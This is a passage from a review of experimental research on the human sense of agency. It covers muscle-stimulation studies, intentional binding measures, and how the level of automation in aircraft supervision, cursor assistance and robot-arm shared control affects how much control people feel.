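| | Pulse at a fixed time | Pulse triggered by the person's muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Agency on green | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Agency on red | 1.5 | 6.1 |
| Average time to tap on green | 232 ms | 242 ms |
| Correct responses, both colours | 50% | 89% |

The ratings on red are very far apart, but they describe different experiences. The fixed pulse made people tap when they were trying to keep still. The other device normally did nothing on red, because there was no muscle activity to trigger it, so its 6.1 is mostly a rating of not being moved. That rating is evidence that the device did not interfere, which matters in practice, but it is not much evidence of how stimulation feels.

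The ratings on green are more informative, because both devices helped people do what they intended. In practice trials without stimulation, participants had taken 258 milliseconds, so the fixed pulse sped them up by about 26 milliseconds and the muscle-triggered one by about 16. According to the 2019 curve, that 10-millisecond difference should change the rating by about 0.2 points, but the rating changed by 1.8. The curve also predicts a rating of about 5.2 for the fixed pulse, but participants gave it 3.5.

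The red trials may explain the gap. People who have repeatedly felt a machine move their finger against their will have good reason to doubt that they caused a tap, even one they wanted. In cue integration terms, they would start each trial with a lower prior belief that they were the cause. Some participants also gave up. One went "loose" because the device was going to fire anyway, and another stopped paying attention. This resembles what happens to supervisors who drop out of the loop, although here it took only 20 trials.

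The red trials also help distinguish feeling in control from being in control. In the 2019 experiment, someone could rate a tap at 5 or 6 even though the finger would have tapped whatever they did. They had no trials on which they had to hold back, so they had no chance to find this out. People using the muscle-triggered device could prevent the stimulation by not moving, but they gave similar ratings, so the ratings alone would not show which machine a person was using.

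Using brain activity to trigger the pulse would come closer to Walter's projector. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which researchers stimulated a muscle when scalp recordings indicated that the person was about to move. This preserved more of the person's sense of agency than earlier methods. However, error rates reached about 30%, and the researchers did not report reaction times, so it is unclear whether people moved any faster. A brain signal comes earlier than a muscle signal and so allows a larger gain in speed, but a system that uses it will more often act when the person did not intend to move.

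### Speeding people up without moving them

In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) tried to avoid forced movement. They held a magnetic coil over the motor cortex and gave a single pulse at about 80% of the strength needed to produce a muscle response. The pulse was meant to make the brain cells easier to activate, so that the person's own command would take effect sooner. The pulse alone did not cause movement.

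Twelve people pressed a key as soon as they saw a flash and heard a beep. They did 20 trials with each of three kinds of stimulation. One was the weak pulse to the motor cortex. Another was a sham pulse to a part of the brain not involved in movement, which produced the same click and tap on the scalp. The third was muscle stimulation, which the researchers timed to speed up the key press by about as much as the weak pulse did.

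Participants felt much more agency with the weak pulse than with muscle stimulation. Agency did not differ significantly between the weak pulse and the sham, but with 12 people the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

The larger problem is that the weak pulse may not have made anyone faster. The main test found no significant difference in reaction time between the three methods (p = 0.097), though an additional analysis that accounted for how much each person varied from trial to trial estimated a gain of about 8 milliseconds. If there was no gain, people kept their sense of agency because the machine had changed nothing, and even for a gain of 8 milliseconds, the 2019 curve would predict very little loss.

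The muscle stimulation in this study scored lower than it had in 2019, even though the task suited it. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes point out that people rate each condition against the others they have just experienced. Participants in 2019 could compare a well-timed pulse with one that came far too early or moved them while they were relaxing. Participants in 2025 compared it with two conditions in which nothing moved them. A score of 4 may therefore mean different things in the two experiments, which is a good reason not to treat the 2019 curve as a fixed property of people.

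### A measure other than ratings

All these results come from asking people how much agency they felt. In *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, Nagai and colleagues (2024) also measured temporal binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its outcome.

This required a different task, because people had to choose when to act, yet the machine had to act before them. Participants held a switch down, let it go when they felt like it, and pressed it again as quickly as possible. The second press took about 123 milliseconds, and letting go triggered a pulse that could make the press happen sooner. A tone sounded 250 milliseconds after the press. On separate trials, participants used a clock like Libet's to report when they had pressed or when they had heard the tone.

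In the first experiment, 48 participants reported a voluntary press 36 milliseconds later when a tone followed it. When the current forced the press, the shift was 13 milliseconds and not statistically significant. Participants reported the tone earlier in every condition, even when they had felt only a tingle and had not pressed anything. The researchers therefore used the shift in the press to tell voluntary movements from forced ones.

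In the second experiment, 17 people made voluntary presses and received a pulse at one of six delays, from 0 to 100 milliseconds after they let go. Only the 20-millisecond delay produced a significant shift in the press, and the researchers chose it as the best setting. But the average shift at that delay was 23 milliseconds, the same as for presses accompanied by a harmless tingle and smaller than the 31 milliseconds at the 60-millisecond delay. Those other shifts were not significant because people's answers varied more. The published average and spread for the 20-millisecond delay give a *t* value of about 2.7, which would not be significant after the usual correction for the experiment's eight comparisons.

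This delay did not stand out in participants' ratings either. Its median rating was 4 out of 7, no higher than for most of the other delays and significantly lower than for presses with only a tingle. In a third experiment, ten men used the same setting in a reaction task. The pulse sped up their second press, and their ratings were not significantly lower than with the tingle. Nagai and colleagues regard this as support for the setting. The evidence from the second experiment is less clear, because the two measures of agency gave conflicting results for the same movements.

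### When people take the credit

These results suggest that people tend to feel a machine-triggered movement as their own if they were already about to make it and the machine was ahead of them by no more than some tens of milliseconds. The movement feels foreign if they did not intend it, whatever the timing, or if it comes before they could have begun it themselves. A machine that waits for a signal from the person's own muscle usually meets both conditions, because the signal seldom appears without an intention to move and leaves the machine little time to get ahead.

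It is uncertain how far ahead of a person the machine can move without the person losing their sense of agency. In the pooled ratings from 2019, agency fell to half the scale at 78 milliseconds, but the midpoints for the two participants whose curves the paper describes were 118 and 128 milliseconds. Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes cite a 2023 study in which people denied being in control on half the trials at a gain of about 40 milliseconds. The go/no-go results suggest that the limit also depends on how often the machine has recently done something the person did not want.

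It is also unclear why people don't notice a small lead. Kasahara and colleagues suggest that the pulse's origin is hard to detect because the pulse falls between the start of the brain's preparation and the moment when people feel the intention to move. But they did not ask participants when they felt that intention, and timings from spontaneous movements may not apply to a quick reaction. They also mention that participants often pressed the screen themselves just after the machine had tapped it, so those who answered "I did it" may have been thinking partly of their own press.

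The experiments were small, mostly with 10 to 17 people, and every task was a simple finger movement. Pedro Lopes co-wrote three of the four main studies, and the fourth, from a different laboratory, gave mixed results. Most of the evidence is ratings by people who knew a device would sometimes move them.

These people also felt their own finger move, whatever had triggered it. Drivers whose cars brake automatically and pilots whose autopilots level the aircraft have no such sensation. Walter's projector is a closer comparison because it changed something outside the body. His patients reportedly felt that it had anticipated them, even though their own brains had given the signal. Dennett and Kinsbourne said he should have varied the delay between the brain signal and the slide change. That experiment would show how large a lead people tolerate from a machine that does not move their bodies.

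## Measuring agency by how long an interval seems

People who rate their own agency know what the researcher wants to find out and may adjust their answers to suit. Temporal binding, the apparent shortening of an interval that Nagai and colleagues measured, largely avoids this problem because people only have to judge when things happened. Its usual name, intentional binding, implies that intention causes the effect, which many researchers now doubt.

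### The 2002 experiment

Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras (2002), in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness*, tested nine people with a clock like Libet's. In the simplest blocks, one event happened on each trial, and the participant reported where the clock hand had been at that moment. There were four kinds of event:

- The participant pressed a key at a time of their choice.
- A magnetic pulse to the motor cortex made the participant's hand twitch.
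- The magnetic device clicked over another part of the brain, without causing any movement.
- A tone sounded.

In the other blocks, a tone sounded 250 milliseconds after the key press, twitch or click. Participants reported the time of the first event in some of these blocks and the time of the tone in others.

People misplace even a single event on the clock, so the researchers measured how far each report moved when the event became part of a pair. Participants placed the key press 6 milliseconds late when it happened alone and 21 milliseconds late when a tone followed. They placed the tone 15 milliseconds late when it came alone and 31 milliseconds early when it followed a key press. This gives:

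Action shift = 21 − 6 = +15 ms

Outcome shift = −31 − 15 = −46 ms

Total binding = 15 − (−46) = 61 ms

The next table repeats the calculation for all three pairs. Positive errors are late and negative ones early.

| First event | Its error, alone and with the tone | Its shift | Tone's error, alone and after the event | Tone's shift | Total binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key press | 6, 21 ms | +15 ms | 15, −31 ms | −46 ms | 61 ms |
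| Click | 32, 25 ms | −7 ms | 15, 7 ms | −8 ms | 1 ms |
| Forced twitch | 83, 56 ms | −27 ms | 15, 46 ms | +31 ms | −58 ms |

The perceived times of the press and the tone shifted towards each other, while those of the twitch and the tone shifted apart. Haggard and colleagues call the second result repulsion, and speculate that the brain separates events in perceived time when the person's own action could not plausibly connect them.

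The apparent size of the repulsion depends on the baseline. Berberian and colleagues illustrate the experiment by applying the shifts to the real 250-millisecond interval, which gives 189 milliseconds for the key press and 308 for the twitch. But participants' average reports put the key press and the tone 198 milliseconds apart, and the twitch and the tone 240 milliseconds apart. The voluntary interval was still shorter, but by 42 milliseconds rather than 119. The 240-millisecond interval is slightly shorter than the real one, but it counts as repulsion because participants placed the twitch so late when it came alone.

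In a second experiment, 12 students pressed a key and reported the time of a tone that came 250, 450 or 650 milliseconds later. When the delay stayed the same throughout a block, the tone shifted towards the press by 97, 35 and 11 milliseconds respectively. When the delay varied unpredictably, the shift was 32 milliseconds at the shortest delay and disappeared at the other two. The 97-millisecond shift was about twice the first group's at the same delay, so the size of the effect can vary a great deal between small groups.

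### Reading a clock or estimating the interval

The clock method measures separately how far the perceived times of the action and the outcome shift, which Nagai's experiments relied on. But it needs separate blocks for each event alone and in a pair, and participants have to watch the clock. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, consider it robust but slow, and poorly suited to complex visual tasks. For example, a pilot could hardly watch the clock and the flight displays together. *Temporal binding past the Libet clock* tested a timer that people listen to instead, and still found that key presses seemed 21 to 33 milliseconds later when a cursor movement followed.

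The alternative is to ask people how long the interval between the action and the outcome lasted. They type a number of milliseconds, or hold down a key for as long as it seemed to last. This is quicker and leaves their eyes free, but it gives a single number, which cannot show whether the perceived time of the action or of the outcome shifted.

Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, used the key-holding version with 40 people. Participants pressed a key, and a picture changed colour 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. They underestimated this interval by an average of 149 milliseconds. In the baseline, a picture appeared and then changed colour without any key press, and they underestimated the interval by 79 milliseconds. The binding is the difference between these two underestimates, 70 milliseconds.

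One explanation of such errors is that the brain times intervals by counting pulses from an internal pacemaker. Suppose the pacemaker normally emits 100 pulses a second, so that half a second contains 50. If it slows by a tenth after an action, the count falls to 45 and the interval seems to last 450 milliseconds. The interval would also seem shorter if the brain missed some pulses while the person was attending to the action.

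A slower pacemaker should shorten long intervals by more than short ones. Earlier studies using interval estimates found that binding grew with the delay, and Berberian and colleagues cite one that found binding at delays of up to four seconds. Gutzeit and colleagues, however, found no significant change in binding between 300 and 700 milliseconds. When binding is measured with the clock, it shrinks as the delay grows. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, also cite evidence that people's scores on the two methods do not correlate, so a result from one method may not hold for the other.

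Each method can also mislead in its own way. The clock method compares a single event with a pair, and the second event may affect people's reports just by drawing attention. Schwarz and Weller tested this in *Distracted to a fault* by making the clock hand change colour in blocks with only one event. People's reports moved towards the colour change, even though it was unrelated to the key press or the tone. With suitable controls, the resulting binding scores did not differ significantly from ordinary ones.

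Interval estimates shift towards the average of the intervals a person has recently experienced, which can hide a real difference between conditions. In one of Wiesing and Zimmermann's experiments, people's estimates of two intervals differed by only about 340 milliseconds, although the intervals themselves differed by 600.

A larger problem is that the most common baseline for interval estimates, in which the participant only watches or hears two events, removes the movement and the feel of the key as well as the intention. Moving can itself change how long an interval seems. A better baseline has someone or something else move the participant's finger, but the movement is still less predictable, because people know when they are about to press a key but often cannot tell when a machine will press it for them.

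In 2019, Takumi Tanaka and colleagues published a meta-analysis of binding studies. It showed that the size of the effect depends heavily on the baseline, according to *No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023). Gutzeit and colleagues report that, for studies using interval estimates, the meta-analysis found an effect of 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.41). If this refers to the spread of individual people's binding scores, about 62% of people would show binding, compared with 50% by chance.

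### Intention, causation or uncertain timing

Haggard and colleagues hold that the brain has a specific process for connecting voluntary actions with their outcomes. A rival account is that people perceive any cause as closer in time to its effect, and that their own actions are just one kind of cause.

Another possibility is that binding is a by-product of uncertain timing. If the brain treats two events as belonging together, it can use its estimate of when one happened to improve its estimate of the other. As in cue integration, the less certain estimate should move further. The tone did move three times as far as the key press in the 2002 experiment, but people's reports of the tone alone varied only slightly more than their reports of the press (standard deviations of 72 and 66 milliseconds). In a simple version of this account, where each shift is proportional to the variance, the tone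 should have moved only about 1.2 times as far. Errors in reading the clock add to both standard deviations, so the real difference in certainty may be larger.

Buehner's experiments produced some of the main evidence for the causal account. In one, people expected an event earlier when they understood what would cause it, whether that was their own action or a mechanical device. In another, Buehner repeated the 2002 experiment but had a machine press the key with the participant's finger instead of using a magnetic pulse. Binding was weaker than for voluntary presses, but it did not disappear or reverse. Kong and colleagues point out that participants could predict their own presses better than the machine's, which might explain the weaker binding. Buehner and Humphreys had earlier shown that an intentional action does not produce binding unless it causes the second event.

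Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to try to remove the intention and leave everything else in place. Co-author Anil Seth describes the experiment in NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019). In one condition, participants pressed a virtual button and saw a virtual hand copy their movement. In a second, they kept still, watched the virtual hand press the button and felt a touch on their finger. In a third, the button went down by itself. A tone always followed, and participants estimated the interval.

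Binding was equally strong whether participants pressed the button or only watched the hand press it, and weaker when the button moved by itself. Seth concludes that binding does not require an intention. He acknowledges that pressing and watching still differed in one way, because people who kept still could not feel their arm moving.

Wiesing and Zimmermann could not reproduce this result in three experiments with 26 people each. The table gives participants' average estimates of delays that actually averaged 467 milliseconds.

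| Experiment | Participant pressed | Virtual hand pressed | Button moved by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delays grouped in blocks, standard hand movements | 271 ms | 335 ms | 308 ms |
| Delays in random order, standard hand movements | 315 ms | 351 ms | 346 ms |
| Delays in random order, recordings of each participant's own movements | 378 ms | 410 ms | 411 ms |

In every experiment, the interval seemed shorter when participants pressed the button themselves, and watching the hand press it never produced binding. The evidence for a difference between pressing and watching was weakest in the third experiment, which was closest to the original. The data there favoured a difference by a factor of about 4, compared with about 3,200 in the first experiment.

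It is unclear why the two teams disagree. Wiesing and Zimmermann had suspected that estimates drifting towards the average hid the difference in the original study, but their own data did not support this. They now suggest that the original hand tracking may have been less precise. Their data do not establish their conclusion that intention causes binding, because participants who pressed the button both intended to press it and felt their arm move, and either could have made the interval seem shorter.

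In *The developmental profile of temporal binding*, a study of children and adults, intervals seemed shortest when participants caused the outcome, longer when the experimenter did, and longest when the two events were unrelated. The difference between the last two conditions supports the causal account. The extra shortening for participants' own actions is similarly ambiguous, since it could come from intention or from the movement.

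Kong and colleagues compared three conditions. The participant pressed a key, the experimenter pushed the participant's finger onto the key, or a tone sounded instead of a key press. In every condition, a cross vanished from the screen shortly beforehand, so participants knew what was coming. After a delay, a final tone sounded, and the 43 participants estimated the interval between the key press or first tone and the final tone. The team repeated the experiment with a visual outcome in place of the final tone.

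Voluntary presses produced no more binding than forced ones, but both produced more than the pair of tones. Kong and colleagues attribute the binding to bodily sensation and prediction rather than intention. This could also explain Wiesing and Zimmermann's results, because their participants felt a movement only when they pressed the button themselves. However, Kong and colleagues cite an earlier study in which forced presses were also predictable but voluntary ones produced more binding at 600 milliseconds, though not at 250. In that study the key pushed the finger upwards, so the two kinds of press felt different.

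Gutzeit and colleagues kept the voluntary key press and changed what people believed about its outcome. In their second experiment, another 40 people pressed a key in both conditions. In one, a white picture turned yellow after the press. In the other, the pictures changed colour at random throughout the trial and once more after the press. The press triggered that last change, but it looked like all the others.

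| | White picture turned yellow | Pictures already changing colour |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility for the change (0–100%) | 79% | 26% |
| Average underestimate of the interval | 131 ms | 143 ms |

People felt much less responsible for the change in the second condition, but underestimated the interval by about the same amount. The data favoured no difference in binding by a factor of about 7, although the researchers chose this analysis only after the planned test found no difference. Gutzeit and colleagues point out that the result also counts against the causal account, because people showed binding for an event that they mostly did not think they caused. They suggest that people may group a key press with the next event simply because both belong to the same trial.

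Either account could be defended by arguing that a rating of 26% still reflects some felt agency. The researchers checked the ten participants with the lowest ratings in the second condition, who averaged 5%, and again found no difference in binding. But with so few people, the data favoured no difference by a factor of only 2.

The evidence that binding requires an intention is weak, although an intention may strengthen binding. There is better evidence that binding is affected by movement, predictability and whether two events seem to belong together. Predicting the exact outcome matters less. Desantis and colleagues, in *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action*, varied whether people could predict which tone their key press would produce, and found no more binding when they could. This makes binding a poor measure of the comparator's prediction error, which should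 have been smaller for the tone people expected.

### Binding, ratings and what people prefer

In the aircraft-supervision experiment by Berberian and colleagues, binding and ratings both decreased as automation increased. This would be expected if they measured the same sense of agency, but automation can change several things at once, so the two measures could have decreased for different reasons.

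Ratings and binding often give different results when researchers change one thing at a time. In Gutzeit's second experiment, participants' ratings differed greatly between conditions, but their binding was the same. Suzuki and colleagues' first experiment found equal binding whether people pressed the virtual button or watched the hand press it, but in a follow-up, people felt more agency when they pressed it themselves.

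Didion and colleagues describe a conflict in the other direction. Obhi and Hall had one person press a button to start a tone while a partner pressed as soon as they noticed the first press. Both people showed binding, but only the one who started the tone said they had caused it. When a computer replaced the partner, people no longer showed the same binding, but they still said they had caused the tone if the researchers told them they had.

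Binding and ratings may disagree because binding measures the feeling of agency and ratings measure the judgement. But this explanation makes the claim that binding measures agency hard to test. If researchers treat agreement as confirmation, and disagreement as a sign that binding measures a different layer of agency, no comparison with ratings can count against the claim. They need other evidence that binding measures a feeling of agency, and the experiments with forced presses were a natural place to look for it.

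Designers also want to know whether either measure predicts how people use a product or whether they like it. Researchers have used binding to compare ways of giving commands. Didion and colleagues cite studies suggesting that binding is stronger when people tap their own skin and weaker when they speak a command. These differences might reflect how much people feel in their bodies while giving the command rather than how much in control they feel.

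There is little evidence that binding predicts what people prefer. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have recently questioned whether indirect measures predict outcomes for users, and they used a questionnaire instead. They asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots. Participants rated their agency about 0.9 points lower on a five-point scale with a robot they had taught and that then acted alone than with one they controlled themselves. With a robot that a stranger controlled remotely, they rated it about 2 points lower than with the one they controlled themselves.

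People gave more weight to keeping control when a task was risky, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. Their preferences also depended on how much they trusted the remote operator. People therefore may not prefer the robot with the higher agency rating for every task. None of the people in the study had used the robots.

In Gutzeit's second experiment, people could sometimes choose which pictures to act on. They chose the ones they could visibly control on 54% of these trials, slightly more than chance, and rated them as more pleasant (74 out of 100, compared with 63). Their preferences matched their ratings of agency, but binding did not differ between the two kinds of picture. They may have preferred the pictures they could control because the others kept flashing different colours, which people found more agitating.

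### Binding in a person who supervises a machine

Suppose a supervisor presses a button to approve an action, and the machine carries it out half a second later. Researchers could compare two displays by asking how long the interval seemed with each. If the press, the delay and the number of events were the same, a shorter estimate with one display would show that the display changed how people perceived the timing, perhaps by making the machine's response easier to predict. Researchers would still have to ask the supervisor whether she felt she had caused the action.

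The comparison becomes harder to interpret if one system requires a press and the other acts by itself, because the second removes both the supervisor's decision and her movement. Kong's results suggest that losing the movement could make the interval seem longer even if the decision had no effect.

When the car brakes before the driver has moved, she has no action of her own to time, but she could estimate the interval between the start of the braking and a chime that follows it. If people can bind events they only watch, though, a short estimate might mean only that she understands how the braking and the chime are connected. Her history with the machine could also affect her estimate. Cai (2024) found that binding increased when people passively watched an avatar act after first controlling its hand. A supervisor who used to do a task by hand might therefore show binding for the machine's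 actions without having any control over them.

A binding score does not measure actual control either. Suzuki's participants showed equal binding in two conditions, although they had no control in one of them. Gutzeit's participants also showed equal binding in two conditions, and they had the same control over the final colour change in both, but this does not establish that binding follows actual control when ratings do not.

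Researchers should be especially careful when using the measure to assess an individual pilot or driver. *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?*, a conference abstract, found the expected group averages in two datasets, but 15 of 35 people in one and 11 of 20 in the other had an average action or outcome shift in the opposite direction. A low score could therefore come from someone who feels fully in control.

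The delays in real supervision are often too long for this method. Most experiments use delays of less than a second, and even the four-second intervals are short compared with the delays in many tasks. Binding experiments offer no tested way to measure how responsible a pilot feels for the effect of an entry made twenty minutes earlier.

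## How the level of automation changes the feeling of control

An autopilot can choose a new heading, set it and turn the aircraft, or it can leave some of those steps to the pilot. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012) tested whether people feel less in control with each step they give up in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*. Participants rated their sense of agency and estimated the interval between an action and its effect, an indirect measure in which a shorter estimate is supposed to indicate more agency.

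### Four settings of an autopilot

Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory took part, none with particular expertise in flying. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its planned route. After a short, unpredictable time, another aircraft appeared on the route, and the display circled it in red. Avoiding it took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to engage it.

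| Setting | What the machine did | What the participant did |
|---|---|---|
| Full operator control | Detected the conflict | Chose, set and engaged the heading |
| Automatic decision | Detected the conflict and chose the heading | Set and engaged it |
| Automatic decision and setting | Detected the conflict, chose and set the heading | Engaged it |
| Full automatic control | Everything | Watched |

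A green light and a short sound marked when the command took effect. After 750, 1,500 or 2,250 milliseconds, a message showed whether the conflict was resolved, and the participant estimated this delay on a scale from 0 to 3 seconds. After the nine trials in each setting, the participant rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre, on a scale from 0 to 3.

With each step of automation, the delay seemed longer and the ratings fell. The most informative comparison is between the three settings in which the participant engaged the heading, because participants pressed the same button and waited for the same message, and only what happened before the press differed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing and preparing an action add to the sense of agency, as the hidden-arrow experiments also suggested. However, choosing and dialling in a heading also keeps participants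 busier than only pressing a button, which might make the wait seem shorter.

### Problems with the evidence

At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, the setting made no significant difference to the estimates. Berberian and colleagues propose that binding occurs within a time window that depends on the task. They compare this to how rats learn to avoid a food that makes them ill, which they do best when the illness follows after the time digestion normally takes. A simpler explanation is that the effect was too small to detect. If automation changed the speed of an internal pacemaker by a tenth, estimates would change by 225 milliseconds at the longest delay but only 75 at the shortest. The smaller change would be easy to miss, because each person gave just three estimates for each delay at each setting and the researchers used a strict threshold (p < 0.01).

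In the fully automatic setting, participants did not press a key, so they judged the interval from the light and sound instead. The lack of a key press could explain the increase between the setting where participants engaged the heading and the one where they only watched, but not the differences between the other three settings.

The researchers also report that the two measures agreed closely, with an average correlation of −0.84 between each person's interval estimates and ratings. But each correlation used only four points, one for each setting, and any two quantities that change steadily with automation will correlate across its levels. Suppose someone's ratings are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and their average estimates are 1,300, 1,350, 1,400 and 1,600 milliseconds. The correlation would be −0.93 even if the estimates depended only on how busy the person had been. To show that the measures share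 a cause, researchers would have to find that they also vary together within one setting, which they can't do with one rating per setting.

The ratings have a different weakness in that they may not reflect how much control participants felt. Participants who only watched were right to say they had done little to cause the manoeuvre. The settings were also easy to tell apart, and Wen and colleagues warn that people who notice several conditions tend to rate each one differently even if they feel equally in control.

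### Warnings, workload and the choice of when to act

A computer can reduce a person's sense of agency just by prompting them to act. For an online experiment reported in *Sense of Agency in Human-Machine Interaction*, Zanatto, Chattington and Noyes (2021) recruited 180 people through a university's student mailing list. One group pressed a key whenever they liked, a second pressed it after the computer alerted them, and for a third the computer acted by itself. A tone followed each action after 1,250 to 2,250 milliseconds, and participants reproduced the interval by pressing the space bar twice.

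People who acted unprompted underestimated the interval by 29 milliseconds on average. Those who received an alert overestimated it by 31 milliseconds, and those who only watched overestimated it by 84. These differences are small relative to the spread of individual errors, which had a standard deviation of nearly 400 milliseconds.

Participants also had to remember either two or eight letters during each trial. The extra letters affected only the group that received alerts, raising its average error from 2 to 61 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that remembering the letters used up attention needed for the main task. The same team's *Human-machine sense of agency* (2021), which used delays of 500 to 1,500 milliseconds, found the greatest binding when automation and workload were both low.

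Zanatto and colleagues recommend that a system give its instructions about two seconds before the person has to act. Their experiment does not support this, because it varied the delay between the key press and the tone rather than the delay between the alert and the key press.

In their preprint *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, Chen and Zhang (2025) divided the decision to act more finely. In one experiment, 43 undergraduates watched a computer inflate a balloon on a screen and pressed a key to stop it. A bigger balloon was worth more money, but it was worth nothing if it burst. The conditions differed only in how the inflation started.

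| How the inflation started | Felt control (1–7) |
|---|---|
| The participant pressed any key at any time | 5.12 |
| The participant pressed a key the computer had chosen, at any time | 4.58 |
| The participant pressed the chosen key within two seconds of a prompt | 4.10 |
| The computer started by itself | 3.77 |

The participants' earnings depended on when they stopped the balloon, and they had equal control over the stopping time in every condition. They still felt less control when they had less say in how the balloon started.

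Losing the choice of when to start lowered the rating by about half a point. Chen and Zhang cite a 2023 experiment in which restricting when people acted did not significantly affect their sense of agency, but restricting what they did or whether they acted reduced it. The results may differ because the balloon started by itself if participants missed the two-second limit, so they also lost some choice over whether to act.

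### When help raises the feeling of control

In all these experiments, the machine took over whole steps. When a machine instead works alongside people and corrects their movements, a little automation can make them feel more in control. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) showed this in two experiments with 30 people each, reported in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*.

Participants used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. Without telling them, the computer reduced the distance between the cursor and the centre by a fixed percentage. Let *T* be the centre of the bar, *J* the position where the joystick alone would put the cursor, and *a* the level of automation, from 0 to 1. The cursor then appears at:

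x = T + (1 − a)(J − T) = aT + (1 − a)J

Suppose the joystick alone would put the cursor 100 pixels from the centre. At 90% automation, the cursor appears only 10 pixels away. But a joystick movement that would shift an unassisted cursor by 50 pixels now shifts the visible cursor by only 5. The factor 1 − *a* therefore reduces the participant's error and their actual control by the same proportion.

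The researchers also tested negative levels of automation, which made the error larger. After each trial, participants rated how much control they had felt and how well they had performed. The table compares their ratings with those for unassisted control.

| Automation | Visible error if the joystick is 100 pixels off | Felt control | Felt performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −66% | 166 pixels | Lower | Lower |
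| −33% | 133 pixels | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% | 67 pixels | Higher | Higher |
| 66% | 34 pixels | No significant difference | Higher |
| 80%, 85% and 90% | 20, 15 and 10 pixels | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% | 5 pixels | Lower | Higher |
| 100% | 0 pixels | Lower | Higher |

Ueda and colleagues conclude that the sense of agency grows with automation and starts to decline above 90%. But felt control was significantly higher than in unassisted control only at 33% automation. The 90% level was the highest they tested at which felt control was not significantly lower than without help, so the decline from the peak may have started below 90%.

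People can feel more in control while their actual control shrinks because they see the improved result but not how much of it they produced. Participants saw the cursor's position, *x*, but had only a rough sense of the joystick's position, *J*, from their hands. If the joystick was 60 pixels off, 33% automation moved the cursor by 20 pixels, which participants could easily mistake for their own good steering. At 95%, it moved the cursor by 57 pixels. The example recordings also show participants steering less accurately as automation increased, probably because they saw fewer errors to correct. This would have widened the gap between their hand movements and the cursor's movements until they could no longer attribute the result to themselves.

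Ueda and colleagues explain the turning point through cue integration. People judge their control by their success when they can't clearly compare the system's movements with their own, and by that comparison once the mismatch is obvious. The researchers therefore expect the turning point to depend on the machine. Someone steering a tanker, which responds slowly, might accept more than 90% automation before noticing that the ship was steering itself.

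The ratings at −66% also show how strongly success affects the feeling of control. At that level, the cursor responded more strongly to the joystick than it did without automation, but participants' ratings of control did not differ significantly from those at 100%, where the joystick did nothing.

Unlike these participants, supervisors usually know that a machine is helping them. Knowing this may not remove the effect. Wen and colleagues describe a replication of their dot-steering game in which players felt more agency with the computer's help than without it, even when they knew about the help.

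Help can reduce people's sense of agency when they feel it working against them. In a driving-simulator experiment that Wen and colleagues review, drivers felt less agency even when the system steered only to stop the car leaving the road, probably because they noticed each intervention. In another study, people operating a construction machine remotely performed better and felt about as much agency as in manual control when the system blended their movements with an ideal path. Their sense of agency fell sharply when the system instead steered the machine towards the goal.

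### Sharing control of a robot arm

A robot arm gave a less encouraging result than the cursor did. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, had 24 people guide an arm towards objects with a joystick. The computer combined each command with its own:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × person's command

The robot's command always pointed straight at the object. As α rose from 0 to 1, participants' scores on all four questions about agency fell, while the arm took a shorter path to the object.

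The formula has the same form as Ueda's, but it blends directions of movement rather than positions. If the person pushes the arm forward while the robot's command points left, the arm veers away from the person's command by 18 degrees when α is 0.25, 45 degrees when it is 0.5, and 72 degrees when it is 0.75. If both commands point the same way, the arm goes where the person wants at any α. Agency scores tended to be lower when the angle was larger, so Collier and colleagues suggest using the angle to monitor one part of a person's sense of agency while that person works.

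The experiments may disagree because Ueda's computer mostly removed errors that participants could not see, while the robot could visibly overrule a direction someone had chosen. Collier's participants also knew about the assistance and had to judge how much they were getting.

Even at an α of 1, participants kept some actual control. The arm moved only while they used the joystick, which normally set its speed, so they could stop the arm at any time. But they could not choose its direction, and they reported little agency.

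Collier and colleagues also found that agency scores were higher when the arm took a longer path (r = 0.52), and described a possible trade-off between agency and performance. As in the cockpit experiment, the correlation pools data from different levels of automation. Raising α shortens the path and lowers agency, so path length and agency would correlate even if neither affected the other.

### Changing the feeling without changing the automation

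Designers often cannot reduce the level of automation, but other factors also affect how much control people feel, including what the machine looks like. Sahaï, Caspar and colleagues (2023), in *Modulations of one's sense of agency during human–machine interactions*, found that people felt much less agency when they shared a task with a servomotor than with another person. Replacing the servomotor with a humanoid robot restored some of that agency.

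The feeling of control can also depend on whether the system tells people what it is about to do. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues tested such messages in two experiments on an aircraft-supervision task, reported in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*. The messages improved both performance and acceptance of the system. According to Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian (2023), in *The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control*, the messages also increased the sense of agency.

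A message can change what supervisors expect and feel even if it arrives too late for them to intervene, but it gives them more actual control only if it arrives early enough for them to object. A designer who wants to increase actual control, and not just the feeling of it, should therefore send the message early and let supervisors cancel the action.

To study reliability, Vantrepotte and colleagues had 34 participants watch a cloud of moving dots and press a left or right key to avoid it. On half the trials participants chose the key, and on the others they had to press the one the computer had chosen. Depending on the block, the computer was less accurate than the participants, about as accurate, or more accurate. On half the trials, it also displayed its confidence in each option. A tone followed the key press, and participants estimated the delay.

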